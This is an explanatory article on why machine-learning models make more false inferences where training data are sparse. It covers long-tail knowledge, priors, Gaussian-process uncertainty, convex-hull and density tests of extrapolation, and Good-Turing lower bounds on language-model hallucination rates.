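# Why models that must infer more from sparse data make more false inferences, and how uncertainty estimates can flag them

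## Sparse data, extrapolation and uncertainty: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Language models learn from text, image classifiers from labelled pictures, and forecasting models from past measurements. A model will usually return an output even when its examples have little bearing on the question, and the output must then come from something other than the examples.

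A small test from May 2025 illustrates most of the ideas in this section. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading openly available language model, for the birthday of the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Stronger models have since made the same kind of error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were asked what the letters PGGB stand for and confidently gave three different expansions, all wrong.

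### What training leaves in a model

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The text came from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). This training, called pretraining, repeats one step many times. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. In much shorter stages that follow, developers tune the model on sample answers and reward good ones. Pretraining text has no labels that mark statements as true or false, as OpenAI pointed out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so pretraining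 can only make the model's output resemble the text.

After training, whatever a language model retains of the text is stored in its parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the parameters can hold by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model must have memorised anything it retained about them. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached this limit, and then general patterns began to replace memorised detail. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to DeepSeek-V3 gives only a rough estimate of 2.4 trillion bits for 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about one bit for every six tokens, far too little to store the text verbatim.

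Users often want general patterns. A model can add two numbers that never occurred together in its training text, because addition follows a rule. Spelling and grammar follow rules too, and large models rarely get them wrong. OpenAI compares two image-recognition tasks. A program given millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to label new ones. If the labels give each pet's birthday instead, no program can learn the task, however advanced, because birthdays are essentially random.

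A model has to store facts like birthdays one by one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) roughly estimates how much storage such facts need. General knowledge about institutions may narrow a founding year to a span of about 500 years, but specifying the right year within that span still takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning can't reduce that number. By the same arithmetic, a birthday takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365). A model of DeepSeek-V3's size can easily store that much, if the training text included the date often enough for the model to retain it.

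### The long tail

Even a training set of nearly 15 trillion tokens contains little about most subjects, because people write about a few subjects constantly and about most hardly at all. If we rank subjects from most to least mentioned and plot the number of mentions, the curve drops steeply, then stays low and almost flat over an enormous number of subjects. This flat stretch is called the long tail. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a training set, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary.

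Collecting more text of the same kind does not help much. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions in five large text collections. For the question of where Dante was born, a relevant document was one that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They then ranked the questions by this count in each collection. The rankings were similar, with a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.97 for every pair of collections, where 1 would mean an identical order. Questions with relatively few relevant documents in one collection tended to have relatively few in the others, even though different teams had gathered the collections by different methods.

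Training data is sparse on many subjects besides obscure individuals. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) group research on sparsely covered knowledge by language, culture, specialism and time. Amharic and Sepedi are among the sparsely covered languages. Models are good at ranking American holidays by popularity but much worse at ranking those of sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. Specialist examples include rare diseases and the procedural rules of lower courts. Examples related to time include events after the developers stopped collecting text and older history that few people have put online.

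Coverage can also be partial, which is harder to notice. For some years Li has asked new models about the USTC Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly treated the contest as real but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. GPT-4o's training data were adequate on whether the contest existed but sparse on what its challenges were called. Data are sparse, in this sense, when few or no training examples bear on the question asked, however large the whole training set is.

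### How a model fills the gap

A model extrapolates when it makes predictions for inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its predictions depend more on assumptions than on examples. The model's prior is what it would predict before seeing any relevant examples. Statisticians sometimes write the prior down as a probability. In a large neural network, the prior is implicit and comes from the network's design and what it has learned about other things.

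Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a learner needs some prior assumptions to learn anything from data, and that the stronger its prior knowledge, the less data it needs. But where data are rare, the "assumption decides the answer", as Henning (2026) puts it in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. In the birthday case, general knowledge about birthdays was enough for all three of DeepSeek-V3's answers to be possible dates in the requested format, but that knowledge gave the model no basis for choosing one date over another.

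A false inference is a wrong output that a model produces by filling a gap in its data. The term applies to image classifiers and weather models as well as chatbots. A more familiar term for language models is hallucination, which means a plausible false statement, but some hallucinations don't come from filling gaps in data. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. They attribute this mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, since language models process text as tokens rather than letters. Other hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text. We learn little about sparse data from either kind, and a count of hallucinations that includes them will overstate how many errors sparse data causes.

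Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is the obvious remedy when a model lacks the answer, and the birthday prompt invited it. But to abstain well, a model needs a usable measure of its own confidence. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that prove correct. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

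A model can be well calibrated even when it has no information about the answer. Suppose a model assigned a probability of 1/365 to each possible birthday of every person it had no record of. Those probabilities would be about right, but if the model had to name a date each time, it would still be wrong in about 364 cases out of 365. The harm comes from presenting a single date without stating that its probability is only 1/365.

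### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted. If a coin is known to be fair, for example, the probability of heads is one half, and observing more tosses will not improve the forecast for the next one.

Now take a coin nobody has tossed before, which might be bent or weighted in any way. Write *a* for its unknown probability of heads and suppose every value of *a* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability that the first toss comes up heads is then the average of *a* over that range,

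∫₀¹ *a* d*a* = 1/2,

the same number as for the fair coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example to show how much a single probability can conceal. A run of ten heads would leave the forecast for the fair coin where it was and would move the forecast for the unknown coin a long way. The extra uncertainty about the second coin is epistemic: it comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. After a thousand tosses an observer would have a good estimate of the coin's bias, and the uncertainty left over would be almost entirely aleatoric.

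Uncertainty about Kalai's birthday is entirely epistemic, because the date is fixed and one reliable document would settle it. Uncertainty about tomorrow's rain is partly epistemic and partly aleatoric. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what one measures. Henning points out that a coin obeys ordinary mechanics, so with precise measurements of the throw, one could learn to predict the result, and the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic.

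The distinction doesn't matter when a decision cannot wait, as some statisticians argue. Someone who has to bet on heads or tails now should treat both coins alike. But a model can often put off the decision by abstaining, passing the case to a person or asking for more data, and asking for more data is useful only if the uncertainty is the kind that data can reduce.

### The claim and the evidence it needs

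The claim is that when data are sparse, a model has fewer examples relevant to a question, so it relies more on assumptions and therefore makes more false inferences.

Having to infer more leads to more false inferences only where the model's assumptions are wrong. A model that has learned to add gets unfamiliar sums right by relying on a rule. The assumption that a country's capital is a large city is right for Paris but wrong for Bern. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. This is probably true of someone picked at random from the population, but users mostly ask about the exceptions, so an assumption that is right on average can be wrong for most of their questions. Abstention also prevents false inferences, since a model that declines to answer makes none. A web search reduces the need to infer by supplying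 the missing document when the user asks.

An estimate of a model's uncertainty can flag unreliable answers. It could have done so in the birthday example, where three attempts gave three dates. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that incompatible answers to a repeated question indicate that the model has no stable answer. But a model can make false inferences from sparse data that its uncertainty estimate doesn't flag. If its assumptions all favor the same wrong answer, it will give that answer every time, with high confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a similar case, in which an image classifier wrongly labeled an image "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence.

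No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Researchers can prove mathematically that errors must occur whatever the model's design, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern. However, the proof rests on conditions that a released model may not meet. Experiments that vary the number of relevant examples and hold the rest fixed are the most direct test of whether scarcity causes the errors, but training costs largely confine them to smaller models. The middle link is the hardest to observe, because a wrong date looks the same whether it came from an assumption or from a garbled memory. Studies of a model's internal computation can sometimes separate the two, at least for the model studied. Error rates of released models show the size of the problem in systems people use, but their link to scarcity is only a correlation, and questions about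 obscure subjects might simply be harder. To address that objection, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for a set of questions and trained a second model without them.

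## Why few examples leave the answer to the model's assumptions

A model's dependence on its assumptions is easiest to see when the model is small enough to work through by hand. Two such models show how scarce data can produce a wrong answer and make it look more certain than it is.

### Averaging a prior with data

Suppose a forecaster has to estimate what share of trains run on time on a newly opened railway line. On other lines about 90% do, so the forecaster starts from a prior estimate of 0.9 and gives it as much weight as ten observed trains. On the new line the true share is only 0.2. A standard way to combine the two is a weighted average,

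estimate = (10 × 0.9 + *n* × observed share) / (10 + *n*),

where *n* is the number of trains observed on the new line. To keep luck out of it, let the observed share equal the true one. (Two trains cannot be 20% on time, but 0.2 is the average over many pairs of trains.) After two trains the estimate is 9.4/12, or 0.78. After two hundred it is 49/210, or 0.23. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior shrinkage.

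The remaining error is 0.7 × 10/(10 + *n*), the prior's error multiplied by the prior's share of the total weight. After two trains, a forecaster who started from 0.25 would therefore be off by 0.04, while the one who started from 0.9 would be off by 0.58.

The forecaster's confidence also depends on the prior. The prior in this calculation is usually a beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over every possible share between 0 and 1. If the first two trains are both late, the estimate drops only to 0.75, and the forecaster puts the chance that the true share is 0.2 or lower at about 1 in 50,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecaster is confidently wrong because the prior's ten imaginary trains outweigh the two observed.

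Discarding the prior rarely helps, because even a rough prior is useful when data are this scarce. The raw share from two trains can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and its typical error is 0.28, compared with 0.06 for the forecaster who started from 0.25. With two observations, any starting point between 0 and about 0.53 beats the raw share on average.

### One observation, two predictions

The on-time share is a single number. Most models predict something that varies with the input, so they also need an assumption about how far the influence of each observation reaches. A Gaussian process makes that assumption explicit. It is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, it assigns every input a mean and a variance, and it assigns every pair of inputs a correlation between their outputs. The formula for this correlation is the kernel. A common choice, the squared-exponential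 kernel, is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length scale, sets the distance over which outputs stay similar.

Take a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and suppose the only observation is a noise-free value of 1 at *x* = 0. The general variance formula, which Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) give in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, then shrinks to 1 − *k*(*x*, 0)², and the prediction is simply *k*(*x*, 0). Here are the predictions for two length scales, with the variance in brackets:

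| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length scale 1 | 0.61 (0.63) | 0.01 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Length scale 3 | 0.95 (0.11) | 0.61 (0.63) | 0.14 (0.98) |

At *x* = 3, the first model's prediction and uncertainty are the same as in its prior. The second model predicts 0.61, and its variance is more than a third lower than before the observation. Both models used the same observation, so the differences in prediction and uncertainty come entirely from the length scale.

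The single observation also can't show which length scale is right, because both models gave a value of 1 at *x* = 0 the same probability beforehand. A second observation could distinguish them. For example, a value of −1 at *x* = 1 would lie two standard deviations from the first model's prediction and six from the second's, which would all but rule out the longer length scale. In practice, people estimate length scales from data, but they need enough of it.

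Another weakness of the variance is that it depends on where the training inputs lie and is largely independent of the values observed there, as Grasselli and colleagues note. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the variance in kriging, as geographers call the method, as completely independent of the observed values. Suppose the observation at *x* = 0 had been 10, ten standard deviations from the prior mean. That should cast doubt on the whole model, but with the kernel held fixed, the second model would predict 6.1 at *x* = 3 and its variance would still be 0.63.

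A Gaussian process at least widens its error bar far from the data. An ordinary neural network returns a bare number. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes what happens in networks built from ReLU units, which join straight pieces into a bent line or surface. The paper fitted such networks to the curve *x*² between −3 and 3. More training points cut the error inside that range by almost a factor of ten, mainly by moving the bends to better places. Beyond the range there are no points to create another bend, so the outermost piece runs on indefinitely. A straight line that leaves the curve at *x* = 3 with the curve's own slope reaches 51 at *x* = 10, where the right answer is 100. (Some networks drift towards a constant output instead.)

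### Many models fit the same few points

The curves *y* = *x*, *y* = *x*² and *y* = *x*³ all pass exactly through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at *x* = 3 they give 3, 9 and 27. Statisticians call this underdetermination. Several models fit the data, so choosing among them requires something besides the data. Henning gives the example of a car that learns to steer from recordings of human drivers. Many hypotheses make the same predictions on the road but different ones off the road, where there are no recordings to distinguish them.

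The model a neural network learns depends partly on chance, because training starts from random parameter values and different starting values can produce different models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) reports the errors of one network trained from 1,000 random starts, and warns that performance on withheld data can vary widely. Predictions also depend on the type of model. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (2022), different types of model disagreed considerably about materials unlike those in the training data. Such disagreement is a useful warning, and ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same task, make use of it. The 2022 paper also found that the built-in uncertainty estimate of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did not effectively separate the unfamiliar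 materials from the familiar ones.

Overfitting is a related failure, in which a model treats accidents of its training sample as patterns. For example, a forecaster who sees two late trains and concludes that every train on the line runs late is overfitting. In principle, the risk grows with a model's flexibility, because a more flexible model can fit more of these accidents. Grasselli and colleagues report that simple feed-forward networks show this tendency when applied to new atomic structures, but that newer designs with physical symmetries built in have not, at least at the sizes researchers have tried.

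A large training set doesn't prevent false inferences if the examples are of the wrong kind. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the formation energy of materials, which is the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. They ran more than 700 tests, each leaving one group of materials out of training. In one test, they excluded every compound containing hydrogen and increased the training set from 10,000 materials to a million. The average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while the error on materials like those in training kept falling. The hydrogen errors, at first centred near zero, became systematic overestimates. Li and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting to the training domain, though they had not identified the root cause. The added materials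 had apparently strengthened an assumption that was wrong for hydrogen.

### When a few examples are enough

Two points are enough to determine a curve if it is known to be a straight line. More generally, a few examples are enough when the model's assumptions rule out nearly all the wrong fits but not the right one.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere else. For certain classes of these functions with many variables, the paper proves that the error outside the training region shrinks at a known rate as data accumulate, even when the test inputs are very different from the training inputs. The proof requires later variables to have smoother and smoother effects. Anyone applying the result to a real problem has to assume that the problem meets these conditions, because the training data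 alone can't confirm it.

Schumacher and colleagues, who work on environmental maps, point out that a single measurement may be enough where there is little noise and where small changes in climate or terrain barely affect the quantity being measured. In a Gaussian process, the length scale is long in such places.

The way a model represents its inputs can also supply the right assumption. Models did well on most of Li and colleagues' tests, which were scored by *R*², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. When one element at a time was left out of training, the best neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, although its training data had no examples of the missing element bonded to anything. Its inputs described atoms by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an unseen element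 still resembled elements in the training data. With this kind of description, even a small training set worked. Using about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, a simple tree-based model scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal was left out, compared with 0.93 on an ordinary test.

A language model in the same study did worst on most of the missing elements, although it did well on ordinary tests. Its input was text descriptions in which each element is just another token. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because this format doesn't show which elements are similar.

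Earlier training can serve the same purpose as the other railway lines did for the forecaster. A language model trained on thousands of biographies has learned how they report birthplaces, so it needs only one sentence from a new biography to say where its subject was born. If that sentence is missing, the model can only guess from the other biographies.

### The dispute over what counts as extrapolation

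If extrapolation is the problem, it would help to detect it. This is easy with one input variable. For example, a model trained on patients aged 25 to 60 extrapolates for a patient aged 70. With several variables, the usual test is whether a new point lies inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The model interpolates for a new point inside the hull and extrapolates for one outside it.

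Restricting predictions to the hull of the data works reasonably well when there are only a few inputs. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) does this with Gaussian processes fitted to sparse measurements from particle physics, because the method performed poorly beyond the measured range.

The definition gives strange results when there are many inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For 100 dimensions that is roughly 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

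They then tested real images, in one case using the internal features of ResNet-18, an image classifier that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of the million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers do very well on such test sets, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, and they called for a better geometric definition.

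Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but disputed the conclusion that networks don't interpolate. A village halfway along a curved road between two others is between them by road, but not on the straight line joining them. Images may similarly vary along a few curved directions within a space of thousands. To find those directions, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128-unit last internal layer of several small classifiers as far as possible without losing accuracy. Four to eight numbers were enough, and in that compressed space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. But *Over-parameterization* (2022) argues that image classification still requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues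 that both accounts are probably right, because the same prediction can be an interpolation along the curved surface and an extrapolation relative to the hull.

That seems correct, and it suggests that much of the dispute is about which space to measure in. In practice, it matters whether predictions outside the hull deserve less trust. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, think it is at least worth reporting which predictions fall outside. They examined tables of data about people, which have far fewer dimensions than images. The share of test cases outside the hull of the training set was 52% in a census dataset used to predict income, 54% in a credit-risk dataset, and about 15% in a set of more than a million health records of US veterans with HIV.

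One of those veterans was severely underweight and had a kidney-function score of 5, where anything below 60 indicates disease. The nearest point in the hull had a normal weight and a score of 88. A model would have to predict this patient's health from people who were much less ill. Yousefzadeh and Cao do not claim that every case outside the hull is abnormal, and their percentages measure where cases lie relative to the hull, not prediction error. They recommend that a model report how far outside the hull a case lies and in which features, so that an expert can review it. This is more useful than reporting only whether the case is outside, because a doctor can judge whether a kidney score of 5 matters to the prediction.

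### Local data density as an alternative

The hull can also mislead in the opposite direction, because an input can be inside it but far from any training data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training points arranged in a circle, where the empty centre is inside the hull. They propose instead measuring local density, which is how many training points lie close to the new input.

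In studies that compared the two measures, closeness to the training data predicted errors better than hull membership did. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the classifiers' features to 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier was right better than hull membership did, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable across datasets and network types. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the forces on atoms. Once they used 10 to 20 numbers to describe each atom's surroundings, nearly all their test cases fell outside the hull, so hull membership did not help predict accuracy. Across seven chemical elements, average errors rose as the density of training points fell.

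Distance to the nearest training point is a flawed measure because that point may be isolated. Schumacher and colleagues tested whether counting all the similar training points works better. They invented an environmental variable for all of Europe, so that they knew its true values, trained a random forest on 100 sampled locations, and used each measure to predict the size of the model's errors. When the samples were scattered at random, nearest-point distance predicted the errors with an *R*² of 0.57 and the count with 0.74. When the samples were clustered, as field data often are, the figures were 0.40 and 0.71.

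Density also explains why so many of Li and colleagues' tests were easy. A material that a chemist would call new can still resemble the training data. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in regions that other materials covered well. When they left out oxygen, only 13% of the oxygen compounds did. The model's *R*² was above 0.9 for those compounds and close to 0 for the other 87%.

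Density predicts the average error in a region better than the error of a single prediction. In most of their tests, Schultz and colleagues could use it to separate good groups of predictions from bad ones almost perfectly. But for a random forest that predicted the strength of steels, the density cut-off that best balanced missed errors against false alarms accepted every prediction, although 36% of them were no better than guessing the average. Some of the difficulty with single predictions is unavoidable, because a poor model is sometimes right by luck.

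Schultz and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates themselves also tended to be unreliable where data density was low, which is where users most need them. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found the same pattern in a search for new materials.

Measuring density still requires an assumption about what counts as close. In the Gaussian process example, an observation three units away is nearby if the length scale is 3 and remote if it is 1. Zeni and colleagues found that their measure changed with how they described the atoms. Schumacher and colleagues weight each variable by its importance to the model, so if the model relies on a spurious variable, the density count will too.

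Birthdays are an extreme case. They follow no pattern, so the length scale is effectively zero and only examples about the person in question count. The number of relevant documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted for each trivia question is a local density. For a fact like a birthday, a language model's training set may contain exactly one relevant document.

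## How often a language model must err on facts it has seen only once

Counting the facts that a training set contains exactly once gives an estimate of how often facts missing from the set will come up. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of false statements for language models that have had only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues then extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

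### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone copies ten birthday notices from local newspapers. Four are for Ana, three for Ben, and one each for Chloe, Dev and Elif. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates the chance that the next notice is for somebody new. It divides the number of people named exactly once by the number of notices, which gives 3/10, or 30%.

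To see why this works, take one notice out of the pile and treat it as the next to arrive. If it is one of Ana's, the other nine still include her, so it names nobody new. If it is Chloe's, none of the other nine mentions her, so it does. Doing this with each of the ten notices in turn produces somebody new three times. (Strictly, this is the estimate for a pile of nine. For a pile of *N* notices it is too high by at most 1/*N* on average.)

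In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the next case is one that never appeared in the sample. Ten notices give only a rough estimate of it. With a million independent draws from any distribution, the Good-Turing estimate has a 99% chance of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

Three of the five people, or 60%, appear once, but the method uses their share of the notices, which is only 30%. For a given kind of fact, the equivalent in training data is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. (Some papers call such facts monofacts.) Adding more text doesn't necessarily eliminate these facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed collections, a constant fraction of the entities still appear only once as the collection grows.

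### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala's main example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People post many reports like this, and few lunches get more than one. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training data occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate then implies that about half of all future reports will describe lunches that are not in the data. A model that imitates the text well will also describe new lunches about half the time. But it has no information about which new lunches took place, and nearly all the conceivable ones did not, so about half of its lunch reports will be false.

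The same model can be very good at prediction. On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" and "salad" are both useful suggestions after "tuna". But using those probabilities to write whole statements leads to errors.

The bound that Kalai and Vempala prove holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training documents, *F* is the number of true statements of the kind in question, and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for statements differ from the statements' frequencies in the source of the training text.

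For lunches, *F*/*H* is tiny. For birthdays it is 1/364, because each true date has only 364 false alternatives. The term in the bound is then 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is above zero only if the singleton rate is above 82%. The proof also covers only text that a model produces without a prompt, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave its three wrong birthdays in reply to a question.

### Generating answers and recognising valid ones

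The theory that Kalai and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026 covers both birthdays and prompts. It starts from the observation that a model must distinguish valid answers from invalid ones, at least implicitly, to generate valid answers reliably.

They make this precise with an imaginary test. Half of the test items are true answers from the same source as the training text. The other half are false answers, picked evenly from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every answer. It accepts an answer if that probability exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and otherwise rejects it. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364. For any model, and any training text without errors,

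error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the largest number of valid answers any question has and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

If the birthdays of a group of people appear nowhere in the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Every date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold, so the model rejects them all. This misclassifies every true date but no false ones, so the model's error rate in the test is 50%. With one valid answer per person and δ equal to zero, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, when generating. The actual rate for a model that picks dates at random is 364/365, also 99.7%.

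The theorem follows from the two kinds of mistake a model can make in the test. One is to accept a false date. The model does this when it gives the date a probability above 1/364, so it will produce that date at least that often when asked. But the date makes up only 1/728 of the test items about that person, because half of the items are false and they are split evenly among 364 dates. This kind of mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error in generating as to the error in the test.

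The model may also reject a true date. In a calibrated model's output, answers below the threshold make up the same share as true answers below the threshold do in the source text. Hardly any of that share of the output can be true, because each true answer below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of it is false. The test's error rate again includes only half of this share, because only half of the test's answers are true.

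### What calibration means here

The quantity δ compares how much of the model's output consists of answers above the threshold with how much of the source text consists of those same answers. Someone with access to the training data could estimate δ by sampling from both the output and the source text.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to keep δ small. If answers above the threshold were too common in the model's output, scaling their probabilities down a little would make the model fit the training text better. They show that δ is exactly the slope of the training loss (the quantity that pretraining reduces) with respect to this rescaling, so a large δ would mean that a simple adjustment could still reduce the loss. Keeping δ small is a weak requirement, because even a model that has learned nothing about the language and gives every string the same probability meets it.

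A large δ weakens the guarantee without removing the errors. Suppose a second model answers "3 July" with complete certainty for everyone in the unknown group. It is wrong as often as the model that guesses evenly. But "3 July" makes up all of its output and only 1/365 of the true answers, so δ is 99.7% and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### The bound for birthdays

To get from this theorem to the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues assume that facts are arbitrary, meaning that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question.

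The training data contains no information about an unseen birthday, so the result would be the same if someone drew the date at random after training. The model therefore gets half of the test items about that person wrong on average, whichever dates it accepts. Accepting more dates makes it reject the true one less often but accept false ones more often by the same amount. Doubling this error rate of one half gives one, so the overall error rate is roughly the share of questions that concern unseen people. This share is called the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates it.

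With *N* training examples, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The 2 appears because a question now has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for chance variation in sampling.

If the singleton rate is 20% and calibration is perfect, the minimum error rate is 20% minus two terms. The first, 2/*E*, is 2/364 for birthdays, or 0.5 percentage points. The second, the sampling term, is (35 + 82.9)/1,000 at one million training examples, or 11.8 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 8%. At one hundred million examples, the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.5 points, which leaves 18%.

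The same theorem also gives an upper bound. Again with 99% probability, some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than the singleton rate × (1 − 1/365) + 13/√*N*. The table compares the two bounds at a singleton rate of 20%.

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24% |
| 1 million | 8% | 21% |
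| 100 million | 18% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 19% | 20% |

The rise from 8% to 19% comes entirely from the shrinking allowance for luck, since the singleton rate stays at 20% in every row. It does not mean that more data causes more errors. The true minimum at one million examples is probably well above 8%, but the proof is too loose to show it.

The model behind the right-hand column memorises every birthday in its training data, including those it saw once, so all of its errors concern people it never saw. Singletons matter to the bound only because their number indicates how many such people users will ask about. A real model may also make errors on facts that it saw once, which would add to the total.

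### Why grammar and capital cities escape

Language models need not make grammar and spelling errors, because grammar and spelling follow patterns. Kalai and colleagues give "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an example of an invalid output. A model can reject that sentence without having seen it, so its error rate in the validity test is low and the lower bound on how often it generates such errors is around zero.

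The model still has to be capable of learning the pattern. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot use a "She" or "He" many words earlier to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair of sentences. More text would not help, because the model's design causes the error.

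Capital cities follow no such rule, since nothing about Australia implies that its capital is Canberra. A model still need not err on them, because there are only about two hundred countries and people write about their capitals constantly. Hardly any capital appears just once in a large training set, so the singleton rate and the missing mass are both close to zero. A model need not err on Einstein's birthday either, because it also appears many times.

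Kalai and Vempala apply this reasoning to invented references. They mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited non-existent cases. Academic articles, at least, tend to appear in several places, because their authors list them on websites and competing indexes catalogue them. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent article titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's parameters must also store much else.

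So the bound covers only part of the problem with sparse data. It counts errors about facts missing from the training data, but not errors about facts that the data mention two or five times and the model fails to retain.

### How well the assumptions hold

Few facts are completely without pattern. Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn this and make fewer errors. They also prove a version of their bound that allows some unseen statements to be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. In this version, the term with *F*/*H* is *r* times as large.

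Patterns can also make the birthday bound uninformative by narrowing the possible answers. If a model could reduce each unknown answer to ten candidates, 2/*E* would be 2/9, or 22 percentage points, enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%. But a guess among ten equally likely candidates is still wrong 90% of the time, so the model can make many errors that the bound doesn't account for.

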